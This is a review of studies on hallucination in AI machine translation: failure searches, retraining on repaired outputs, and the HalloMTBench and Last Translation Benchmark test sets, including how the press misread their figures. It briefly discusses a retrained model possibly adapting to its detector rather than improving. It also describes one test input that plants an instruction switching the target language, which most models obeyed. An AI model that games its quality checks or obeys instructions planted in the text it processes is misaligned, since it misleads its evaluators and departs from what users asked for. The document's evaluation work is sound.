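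Tang and colleagues read through the failures and noticed that many of the source sentences contained quotation marks, web addresses or online handles, or words in capitals. They tested whether the model hallucinated at a different rate on sentences with each feature than on other sentences. The table gives the p-values, the probabilities of seeing a difference at least as large if the feature had no effect.

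| Feature | German | Czech | Russian | Icelandic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 0.54 | 0.000003 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.56 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Web addresses or handles | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Words in capitals | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

Quotation marks clearly matter in three languages, and web addresses clearly matter in Chinese. The evidence for capitals is weaker, because 15 tests of features with no effect would produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. The researchers also chose the features after looking at failures. If they tested the features on those same failures, the p-values are too low.

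A p-value depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the effect, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. The researchers report no effect sizes. Suppose that 10% of all sentences contain quotation marks, but 15% of the hallucinated ones do. With the 39 German cases, this difference gives a p-value of about 0.3. With the 2,192 Chinese cases, it gives one below 10⁻¹⁴. The German results are therefore compatible with a sizable effect. A small number of cases is a less convincing explanation for Icelandic, which had twice as many cases as Czech or Russian and still showed no sign of an effect from quotation marks.

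The length of the source made almost no difference. Sentences that led to hallucinations averaged 155 characters, compared with 148 for the others. Their translations averaged 839 characters, compared with 150 for the others, because of repetition. A developer could catch many of these failures by looking for translations that are several times too long.

### Which sentences fail in more than one language

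Tang and colleagues translated the same English sentences into all five languages, so they could see whether the same ones failed each time. Mostly, different sentences failed in different languages. Of the 47 development sentences that failed in German, 7 also failed in Chinese and 3 in Czech. They conclude that the source sentences have no strong patterns that trigger hallucinations across languages.

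The overlap is small but much larger than expected by chance. If failures in two languages were unrelated, the expected number of shared sentences would be the product of the two failure counts divided by 473,000.

| Languages | Failures in each | Shared sentences | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German and Chinese | 47 and 2,178 | 7 | 0.2 |
| Czech and Russian | 202 and 186 | 10 | 0.08 |
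| Czech and Icelandic | 202 and 384 | 9 | 0.16 |
| Russian and Chinese | 186 and 2,178 | 17 | 0.9 |
| Icelandic and Chinese | 384 and 2,178 | 16 | 1.8 |

A sentence that fails in Czech has about a 5% chance of also failing in Russian, compared with 0.04% for sentences overall. Some sentences are therefore much riskier than others regardless of the target language, and results pooled across languages are not independent. A list of failures in one language is a reasonable place to start looking for failures in another, but a poor substitute for searching that language.

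### Training the model on its own failures

To use the failures for training, the researchers needed a better translation of each sentence. They tried several methods and found that the same model could nearly always produce one. They randomly sampled 40 new translations from the model, excluding any token with a probability below 0.02, and used LaBSE to pick the one closest in meaning to the source. On the development failures, 99.6% of these replacements scored below the 0.5 cutoff, compared with 96.5% of translations from NLLB-200.

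Switching off random parts of the network had worked well for the German-English system of 2022, but it did much worse here, repairing only 67%. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is because Llama 2, unlike most older translation systems, was not trained with parts switched off.

This gave 16,612 pairs of a hallucinated and a repaired translation, half of them Chinese. The researchers trained the model on them with contrastive preference optimization, a method that shows a model two answers to the same input and makes the better one more probable. For a source $x$, a good (repaired) translation $g$ and a bad (hallucinated) one $b$, the loss is

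$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{P(b \mid x)}{P(g \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right) - \ln P(g \mid x)$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives a translation, and $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the pairs. The left-hand term compares the two translations. It is 1.31 if the repaired one is $e^{10}$ times less probable than the hallucination, 0.69 if they are equally probable, and 0.31 if the repaired one is $e^{10}$ times more probable. The right-hand term falls as the repaired translation becomes more probable, as in ordinary training. The researchers also added a small adjustment that gives more weight to pairs with very different hallucination scores.

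Both terms were necessary. Training with only the right-hand term lowered the average hallucination rate from 0.13% to 0.08%, but German hallucinations rose from 47 to 124. Training with only the comparison term greatly improved four languages, but in Russian it led to 83,836 hallucinations in 473,000 sentences. The comparison term depends only on the ratio of the two translations' probabilities, so training can reduce it by making both translations less likely, as long as the bad one's probability falls further. This may have happened in Russian.

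Training on the pairs alone lowered general translation quality by 1.0 point on a 100-point COMET scale. The researchers recovered most of that loss by mixing in the data that ALMA-7B-R's developers had used to improve its ordinary translations. The table shows this final model's hallucination counts on the test set.

| Target language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| German | 39 | 1 |
| Czech | 179 | 4 |
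| Russian | 196 | 0 |
| Icelandic | 388 | 35 |
| Chinese | 2,192 | 80 |

The average rate fell by 96%, from 0.127% to 0.005%. In French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training data, it fell by 89%, from 0.273% to 0.030%. French improved least, with a remaining rate of 0.08%. The improvement in these three languages suggests that the model learned something general, such as not to start repeating itself, rather than just memorizing better translations of particular sentences.

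Some of the failures after the training were new. In Chinese, more than half of the 80 failing sentences had been fine before it. Even a small change to a model can therefore produce new failure inputs, and a developer who retested only the old ones would not find them.

### Whether the improvement depends on the detector

Tang and colleagues used BLASER-QE to select the hallucinations, screen the repairs and measure the result. Training could therefore have taught the model to produce translations that score well on BLASER-QE without being more faithful to the source. They recognized this risk and repeated the evaluation with the n-gram rule, which they had not used to choose the data. By that measure, the average hallucination rate fell from 0.81% to 0.06%, a 92% reduction.

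This is good evidence that the model repeats itself less, but not that it produces fewer detached hallucinations without repetition, which the rule can't detect. Going by the rule, 14% to 42% of the original hallucinations were of this kind, depending on the language. Only BLASER-QE provides evidence that these declined, since the researchers don't report a human check of the retrained model's output.

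The reduction was largest, at 96%, at the 0.5 cutoff used to select the training data. It was 87% at 0.45 and 75% at 0.4. In German, the number of translations scoring at least 0.4 fell only from 199 to 111. Smaller reductions at lower cutoffs are partly expected, since the milder cases include more ordinary errors, which training on severe failures would not fix. The same pattern would appear if the model had partly adapted to the detector. Having people check a sample of translations that scored just below the cutoff could help distinguish between these explanations, which the scores alone cannot do.

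One published example shows why such a check would be useful. The source headline is about drought plans being stepped up because of water demand. The original model's translation repeatedly attributed this to increased water availability. The retrained model produced a fluent German headline without the repetition, which the researchers list as a success, but the new translation still attributes the drought plans to rising water availability.

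The cutoff probably explains part of the result. When the researchers instead collected training pairs with a cutoff of 0.45, which gives more examples but includes milder errors, the retrained model hallucinated more than three times as often (0.018% against 0.005%). A few hundred clear failures can be more useful for training than a larger number of doubtful ones.

### A much larger set of human labels

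Human labels would remove some of this dependence on BLASER-QE. HAT, the collection of about 350,000 human-labeled translations, is roughly 50 times as large per language pair as HalOmi. Its first author, Rajen Chatterjee, also co-wrote the ALMA-7B-R study. Chatterjee and colleagues divided HAT into training, development and test sets, so researchers can use it to train detectors as well as compare them. They also tested automatic quality scores and language models on it to give other researchers baseline results.

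HAT has at most 10,000 translations for a typical language pair. If these were chosen at random, they would contain about one hallucination at ALMA-7B-R's rate for German. When hallucinations are this rare, collecting a useful number of examples requires favoring suspicious translations, using weaker systems or counting milder errors. The share of hallucinations in the collection then no longer shows how often they occur in ordinary use.

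### Predicting difficulty from the source alone

All these searches translate first and look for failures afterward. If researchers could predict from the source which sentences will fail, they could skip most of the 15,000 translations that each German example required. Nobody has published such a predictor for hallucinations, but predictors do exist for translation difficulty, a related property.

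Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, define the difficulty of a text by the quality score of its translation. The text is difficult for a given system and target language if the translation scores badly. A difficulty estimator has to predict this score without seeing the translation. To evaluate an estimator, the researchers compare its ranking of texts with the ranking by human scores. Leaving ties aside, they measure the agreement as

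$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's rank correlation is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. The researchers compute it separately for each system and target language, then average over the systems for each language, and then over the languages. They call the result the difficulty estimation correlation, or DEC.

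They used the test sets of the 2024 WMT competition, for which people had scored the translations of many systems.

| Estimator | DEC |
|---|---|
| Rarity of the words | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o, told the target language | 0.08 |
| Length of the text | 0.12 |
| Sentinel-src-24, a model trained for this purpose | 0.18 |
| Actual scores, averaged over systems and languages | 0.22 |

Sentinel-src-24 did best, but its value of 0.18 means that it puts only about 59% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. There is little room for improvement, since even the true human scores in the last row, which no estimator could know in advance, reach only 0.22. The limit arises because different texts are difficult for different systems, while an estimator that sees only the source gives a text the same estimate for every system. Difficulty matched only weakly between systems, and even less between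 the systems and a human translator.

### Why a difficult sentence is not necessarily a risky one

Selecting the most difficult sentences can miss rare hallucinations, because difficulty reflects the typical translation. Suppose that a system translates one sentence almost perfectly, for a score of 95, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hallucination that scores 0. The expected score is 94.9. Another sentence always gets a mediocre but faithful translation that scores 80. A perfect difficulty estimator would rank the second sentence as more difficult, so the search would select it even though only the first can produce a hallucination.

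The published findings also suggest that a text's difficulty and its tendency to cause hallucinations depend on different features. Every estimator that Proietti and colleagues tested strongly favored long texts, but source length had almost no effect on whether ALMA-7B-R hallucinated. When they read 200 texts that a later version of Sentinel-src had rated as very easy or very hard, the easy ones were often single words, such as "Washington". In HalOmi, very short sources were among those that caused full hallucinations. The two properties do overlap in some ways, since the hard texts included headlines and incomplete sentences. None of these studies checked whether sentences that had caused hallucinations got high difficulty scores, though this would be easy to test on the ALMA-7B-R failures.

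The organizers of the 2025 WMT competition used the same later version, Sentinel-src-25, to choose some of their test texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier test sets had become too easy to show differences between the best systems. The organizers estimated the difficulty of each paragraph, averaged the estimates over each document and kept the most difficult documents. For speech, they collected about 2,700 video clips per language, discarded 90% at this stage and then removed about two thirds of the rest by hand.

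The organizers applied this method to news, speech and social media posts, but they had too little literary text to be selective. Human judges then gave the literary texts the highest scores in most languages, and speech the lowest. This would be expected if the selection worked, but the speech texts were also automatic transcripts with errors, which would make them difficult anyway. The organizers did not have people score a randomly chosen set for comparison, so the effect of the selection is unknown.

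The test set was hard enough that even the best system for a language often scored below 90 out of 100. The best systems had almost always scored above 90 the year before. For most texts, though, at least one system still produced a nearly perfect translation.

The competition's organizers wanted to measure how well systems translate sensible text, not to find hallucinations, so after the automatic selection they read the texts and discarded garbled ones. This would have removed some of the inputs most likely to cause hallucinations. For most languages, the judges marked errors only as minor or major, so the results don't distinguish hallucinations from serious mistranslations. Kocmi and colleagues did check automatically for output in the wrong language and for copied source text, and found that two of the smaller language models in particular had copied large parts of the English.

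### Rewriting sentences until they are difficult

Selection can only find difficult sentences that already exist, and *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (Zouhar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that there are too few of them. Its alternative, MT-breaker, has a language model repeatedly rewrite an ordinary sentence to make it harder to translate. After each rewrite, the model receives the tested system's translation and uses it to write the next version. After ten rounds, the method keeps the version whose translation has the worst automatic quality score.

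The test covered Google Translate and three Google language models, using 100 English texts from the WMT competition. The average translation quality score fell from about 89 out of 100 for the original texts to 72 for the rewritten ones. When the model could write texts from scratch, the score fell to 52. Those texts had an average naturalness rating of only 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the originals and 83 for the rewritten ones.

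About half of the added difficulty carried over from one system to another. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 90 on the original texts, 77 on texts rewritten to be hard for it, and 83 on texts rewritten to be hard for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the method finds both general difficulties and weaknesses specific to one system.

MT-breaker is closer to the altered-sentence experiments than to a search through real text, because it creates new sentences by rewriting existing ones. For example, it changed "Heheh not one but three!" to "Heheh not one, two, but three!!!11!oneeleven". A person might well post something like that, and it combines several features that caused trouble in noisy comments. But Zouhar and colleagues measured translation quality and did not count hallucinations, so the lower scores could come entirely from mistranslated jokes and slang.

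## HalloMTBench: inputs on which leading language models failed

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs*, published in October 2025 by researchers at Alibaba and Tianjin University, describes a search like Apple's, but with four commercial models instead of ALMA-7B-R. The researchers had these models translate millions of sentences and collected the failures in a test set called HalloMTBench. They then tested 17 models on the source sentences in that set. The failure rate was about 0.03% in the search and at least 33% on the test set. News reports have mostly repeated the test set figures.

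### From 4 million sentences to 5,435 failures

The researchers randomly sampled English sentences from the materials of the 2024 WMT competition and from HPLT, a large collection of web text. For each of 11 target languages, they took 150,000 sentences from WMT and 220,000 from HPLT, or 4.07 million across all the languages. They class all 11 as high-resource: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese.

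GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-Max each translated every sentence into its assigned language, producing about 16 million translations. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged the translations, answering a separate question for each kind of failure, such as whether the translation repeated words. If at least two of the three judges found a failure, the translation became a candidate.

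Five professional linguists checked the candidates, confirmed 5,435 as real failures, and sorted these by type. Lead annotators reviewed a tenth of each linguist's daily work, and agreement stayed at 0.8 or higher on a scale where 0 is chance. The five linguists covered 11 languages, so each must have handled more than two on average.

Confirmed failures make up 1 in 3,000 translations, or 0.033%. This is a minimum, because people read only the translations the judges had flagged. Even if someone read 10,000 translations the judges had passed and found no failures, the true rate could still be nearly twice 0.033%.

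### Four kinds of failure

The researchers count any output that departs from the source or from the instruction to translate. They divide the failures into four types:

| Type | English source | Target language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated | "me: tbh i liked you blah blah blah" | Chinese | "Honestly, I liked you. Blah blah blah." |
| Wrong language | "Small arms (24 September 1999; 26 September 2013)." | Japanese | The same line in what the researchers consider Chinese |
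| Invented addition | "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs." | Chinese | A correct translation that adds "on Tmall", the name of a Chinese shopping site |
| Repetition | A sentence about the location of a hotel | Chinese | The character for "trade", over and over |

Only the last two types are hallucinations in the sense of content detached from the source. An accurate translation in the wrong language is useless to someone who can't read it, but it doesn't mislead them. Wrong-language output made up 69% of GPT-4o-mini's failures and 67% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, so at most a third of each model's failures would count under this narrower definition. None of the four types covers omissions, although the general definition seems to include them.

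Wrong-language and untranslated output may also have a cause other than detachment. *Finding the Translation Switch*, by much of the same group, tested Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model from 2024, on about 900 ordinary sentences per language. Unfaithful translations, output in an unexpected language, empty output and refusals all counted as failures. The model failed on 19% of sentences into Chinese, 29% into Russian, 31% into Japanese and 42% into Arabic.

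The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, to look for features that were active whenever the model translated. Doubling the strength of one such feature, found on English-Chinese data, cut the failure rate from 19% to 10% for translation into Chinese and from 42% to 29% for translation into Arabic. It also made the model more likely to write the phrases it usually uses to introduce a translation. Many of the failures were therefore probably failures to start translating, rather than cases where the model lost track of the source partway through. The published rates don't separate the types of failure, so it isn't clear how many were failures to start.

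The table's example of a wrong-language error is probably a correct Japanese translation. Japan's foreign ministry writes "small arms" with the same four characters as the output, and Japanese and Chinese write dates the same way. To check the language, the researchers showed the judges only the translation and asked them to name its language. A short text without Japanese phonetic letters looks Chinese, and the linguists apparently accepted the judges' answer.

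### Telling an invention from an explanation

Additions are also difficult to judge because good human translators sometimes add words to help the reader, a practice called explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found that language models do this too. Translating into Italian, models expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales" and "DOJ" to the Italian for "Department of Justice", and they replaced "A&E" with the Italian term for an emergency room. A model translated "Al's was around the corner" as the Italian for "Al's shop was around the corner".

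The same researchers treat the inserted "North Korea" as an invention because nothing in that sentence identifies the country. A workable test is whether an informed reader could recover the added information from the source. The test is easy to apply to abbreviations but harder to apply to Al's, which could also be a bar, unless the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.

Vasileva and Sim tried to detect small unwarranted additions automatically by matching each Italian word with an English one and flagging any run of two or more unmatched words. In a test on 197 translations, the method flagged 17 of the 22 that contained such an addition, but also 59 that did not.

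Legitimate explanations make the problem harder in principle, but only 3 of this detector's 59 false alarms were explicitation in the strict sense. Many of the others came from bad word matching or from ordinary differences between the languages, as when "get" became three Italian words meaning "will have at their disposal". The detector missed five additions, each a single word long. In one, the translation described "a view of the sea" as breathtaking.

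The HalloMTBench judges had to look for "specific factual information" in a translation that was missing from the source. They would probably accept the breathtaking view, though a strict judge might object to "New South Wales". The panel of judges agreed with the linguists on 94% of the invented additions, compared with nearly 100% of the other types. Small inventions that sound natural are the ones the judges most likely missed among the 16 million translations.

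### Differences between languages and models

Each target language had 1.48 million translations, so the published counts can be converted into rates:

| Target language | Confirmed failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1,025 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Japanese | 784 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Vietnamese | 698 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The other seven, on average | 411 | 1 in 3,600 |
| Chinese | 51 | 1 in 29,000 |

Chinese had by far the fewest failures here but was ALMA-7B-R's worst language. A language with few failures in one model may therefore have many in another, although the two studies also used different definitions and detectors.

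Part of the gap between languages comes from counting wrong-language output. The models often produced Chinese when asked for Japanese, and Spanish or another Romance language when asked for Portuguese. The researchers attribute this to shared characters and vocabulary. But a judge that sees only the translation is also most likely to confuse these languages. For example, "casa grande" means "big house" in both Portuguese and Spanish. An unknown number of the Portuguese and Japanese cases may therefore be correct translations. Such confusion can't explain the count for Vietnamese, which doesn't resemble any of the other ten languages in writing.

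GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed mainly by producing output in the wrong language, while 69% of Qwen3-Max's failures were invented additions. Searching with only one of these models would have given a misleading picture of how language models fail.

The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding good answers, makes models more likely to mix languages. Their main evidence is a wrong-language figure of 87.9% for translations into Vietnamese by DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained this way. DeepSeek-V3, the related model they use for comparison, had trouble mainly with Arabic. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single pair of models and the paper doesn't explain what the 87.9% is a share of.

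### Very short and very long texts

The failure rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones. If the 0.24% counts only confirmed failures, it is about seven times the overall rate.

According to the researchers, short texts give a model too little context, which leads to generic or ungrounded translations. The fragments that caused full hallucinations in HalOmi fit this explanation. But language is also hardest to identify in short texts, so some of the peak may consist of correct translations whose language the judges misidentified. The "small arms" line is 50 characters long. Separate length curves for invented additions and wrong-language output would help settle this, but the paper gives only one curve for all types.

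Tang and colleagues found that sentence length had almost no effect with ALMA-7B-R, but they had filtered out the shortest sentences. The remaining sentences averaged about 150 characters, within the range where the hallucination rate on HalloMTBench is lowest.

The researchers suggest that models fail on long texts because their attention drifts. A simpler possibility is that a long text gives a model more opportunities to fail. If every 100 characters carried the same small risk, a text of 1,000 characters would fail about five times as often as one of 200. Showing that models get worse as a text goes on would require the failure rate per character, which the paper doesn't report.

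### What a score of 33% means

In the benchmark, 17 models translated the source sentences that had produced the 5,435 failures, and the same three judges decided which of the new translations failed. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest failure rate at 33.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.5% and GPT-4o at 33.6%. The difference between first and third place is about 23 translations, which is too small to be meaningful.

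The highest rate was 84.0%, for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. The paper also gives a range of 33% to nearly 58%, which evidently covers only the other 16 models, since the same passage calls Seed-X-PPO-7B an outlier. With that model included, the range is 33% to 84%.

These failure rates were measured on sentences that the researchers kept because a model had failed on them, so they give almost no information about how often a model fails in ordinary use. Suppose that a million sentences include 300 on which every model has a one-in-three chance of failing, and that no model fails on the rest. A model that translates the million fails about 100 times, an everyday rate of 0.01%. Another model that translates only those 100 sentences fails on about 33 of them and scores 33%. If the million included only 30 such sentences, the everyday rate would be ten times lower,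 but the score would still be 33%.

On the unselected sentences, the confirmed failure rate was 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000, a thousandth of the lowest benchmark score of 33%. If each sentence had a 33% chance of being hallucinated, 98% of ten-sentence emails would contain at least one hallucination, compared with about one email in 300 at the 0.033% rate.

Press reports nevertheless treated the benchmark scores as hallucination rates in everyday use. Slator's trade-press article *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reports that even top models "continue to hallucinate frequently", with rates from 33% to nearly 60%. It mentions that the benchmark is a stress test, but not that every sentence in it had already made a model fail. It also wrongly describes omissions as one of the failure types.

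Alpha Omega Translations, a translation company, repeated the figures in its post *AI Translation and Hallucinations* (2025) under the heading "Widespread Hallucination Rates Detected". A year after the paper, Voss (2026) presented them as the rates at which language models hallucinate in translation, in *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients*. The article cites them alongside the case of a hospital where 47 documents contained wrong medical terms, although terminology errors are a different problem and HalloMTBench is not a test of medical text.

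This mistake is easy to make because the paper calls the benchmark scores "hallucination rates" and concludes that hallucination is still a pervasive issue. It gives both the 16 million translations and the 5,435 failures, but never divides the failures by the translations.

Gemma-2-2B-IT had rates above 30% on ordinary text when translating into Japanese and Arabic, but it has only 2 billion parameters, and the definition of failure was again wide. GPT-4o-mini's 33% was measured on selected sentences, so it does not show that GPT-4o-mini is about as unreliable a translator as Gemma-2-2B-IT.

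### Models that supplied or judged the failures

The four models that produced the original failures are also among the 17 in the ranking, which puts them at a disadvantage. The researchers set the temperature to 0 both times, so that each model mostly chose the most probable token and would tend to repeat its earlier output. If a model supplied a share $c$ of the sentences and fails on all of them again, and it fails on a share $r$ of the sentences that other models supplied, then

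$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,r$$

Suppose GPT-4o-mini supplied a quarter of the sentences and failed on all of those. Its score of 33.2% would then mean that it failed on only 11% of the others, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11 ≈ 0.33. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied none, so its score of 33.5% is its failure rate on other models' sentences. That rate would be about three times GPT-4o-mini's, although the two models' overall scores are nearly the same.

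Each entry in the dataset lists the model that produced the failure, so a fairer ranking could score each model without the sentences on which its own failures were collected. This would still not be completely fair, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are closely related to models that supplied failures, and related models may share weaknesses.

All three judges are also ranked, and two of them came second and third. A judge may prefer its own translations. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Last Translation Benchmark* by comparing how a model ranks its own translations with how other models rank them. When six models gave general quality scores, five ranked themselves too high, by 10% to 28% of the number of models in the ranking. A bias of 10% would be two places in a ranking of 20. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked itself too low.

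The bias of those five fell to between 4% and 9% when they only had to check specific rules written for each sentence. The HalloMTBench judges also answered specific questions, and no judge could decide alone, so self-preference is probably a minor problem there. It could still change the ranking of models less than half a percentage point apart.

### An agreement figure that leaves out false alarms

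The researchers defend their panel of judges by citing its agreement with the human labels, which ranged from 93.7% for invented additions to 100%. But they measured agreement only on the 5,435 confirmed failures, which were in the dataset because the same panel had flagged them, so high agreement was nearly guaranteed. It shows that the judges give consistent answers, but not how many failures they miss.

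The comparison also gives no information about false alarms, because it included no correct translations. The paper doesn't report how many of the panel's candidates the linguists rejected, which would have given some idea of how common false alarms were. The linguists could remove false alarms in the original search, but nobody did so in the ranking of the 17 models, because the panel's verdict was final.

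Suppose the judges catch 97% of real failures and wrongly flag 10% of good translations. A model that really fails on 26% of the sentences would then have a measured failure rate of 33%. If the judges wrongly flag 20%, a model that really fails on 17% would get the same score. These false-alarm rates would be very high on ordinary text, but the benchmark consists of sentences whose translations the judges had already flagged once, so it probably contains many that confuse them. If a model correctly translates the "small arms" line into Japanese, the judges may well mark it as a failure every time.

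The panel could be tested on the correct translations in the 2022 German-English dataset. The share it flags would directly measure its false-alarm rate, at least for translation into English.

### Whether the sentences will trouble later models

Leading models had a 0% hallucination rate on older test sets, including HalOmi and the German-English dataset, so the researchers conclude that those sets are obsolete and hide the models' real weaknesses. But the older sets were built in much the same way as HalloMTBench, from sentences on which particular systems had failed or produced suspicious output. If such sentences no longer cause failures a few years later, HalloMTBench may become obsolete too.

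HalloMTBench is not fully comparable with older sets. It covers only translation out of English, while the German-English dataset covers only translation into English, where a model is unlikely to pick the wrong language. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the wider definition and the choice of directions, and better models presumably account for much of the rest.

HalloMTBench's failures partly carry over to other models of the same period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which supplied none of the sentences, failed on a third of them and translated the rest acceptably. Even allowing for false alarms, that failure rate is far above the rate on random sentences, so these sentences must be riskier in general.

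How long a test set stays difficult probably depends on how strict the selection was. HalloMTBench required only that at least one of four models fail on a sentence. If each model has an independent 1% chance of failing on a sentence, the chance that at least one of four fails is about 4%. Many such sentences can therefore enter a large set by chance, and later models will rarely fail on them. If at least eight of ten models had to fail, such a sentence would almost never qualify, while one on which each model has a 90% chance of failing would qualify 93% of the time.

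Zouhar and colleagues used this stricter rule for the Last Translation Benchmark, the closest comparison for models of 2026. Contributors wrote or chose its inputs instead of taking them from a search through existing text. For each input, they added a correct translation and rules that any good translation must satisfy. They could see how up to ten models translated each attempt, and an input qualified only if the translations from all but two of the models broke a rule. Contributors averaged ten attempts per valid input. By September 1, 2026, the set had 3,456 inputs in 109 languages.

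One such input is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated it into Czech with the word for female nurses. The researchers selected 911 text inputs for evaluation, partly for their difficulty. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro satisfied all the rules 42% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 32% of the time. Contributors had seen the output of both models. Among 19 models whose output they had never seen, GPT-5.6 Luna did best, at 19%. The inputs were therefore also hard for unfamiliar models, but all of those models were available by the time the set came out, so the results don't show how the next generation will do.

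Most of these failures involve idioms, double meanings and cultural knowledge, and are not hallucinations. The models could usually avoid them when told what to look for. Showing a group of language models the rules before they translated raised their average pass rate from 7% to 90%, though some rules more or less contain the answer.

A language model sorted the inputs by type of difficulty and applied the label "irrelevant" 223 times, for output that has little to do with the source. In one such case, GPT-5.4 Mini turned classical Telugu verse about people who fail to lift a bow into lines about a forest and mountains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, translating into Arabic from Sandawe, a language with very little text, rendered "What's your name?" as "Have you seen the rabbit?" Recent models thus still produce detached hallucinations, but these inputs were chosen to be difficult, so they can't show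 how often this happens.

Models also still produce output in the wrong language. One English input, which was supposed to be translated into French, begins with a false correction that changes the target language to Japanese. Most of the language models translated the rest into Japanese, but Google Translate did not. HalloMTBench would count this as a hallucination, although the models had followed an instruction that the contributor planted in the text.

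Zouhar and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test that doesn't estimate typical quality. To keep it difficult, they plan to publish new versions and replace the models that contributors see with newer ones. This should help, but a model's scores on two versions won't be directly comparable, because contributors will have chosen the inputs to make different systems fail.
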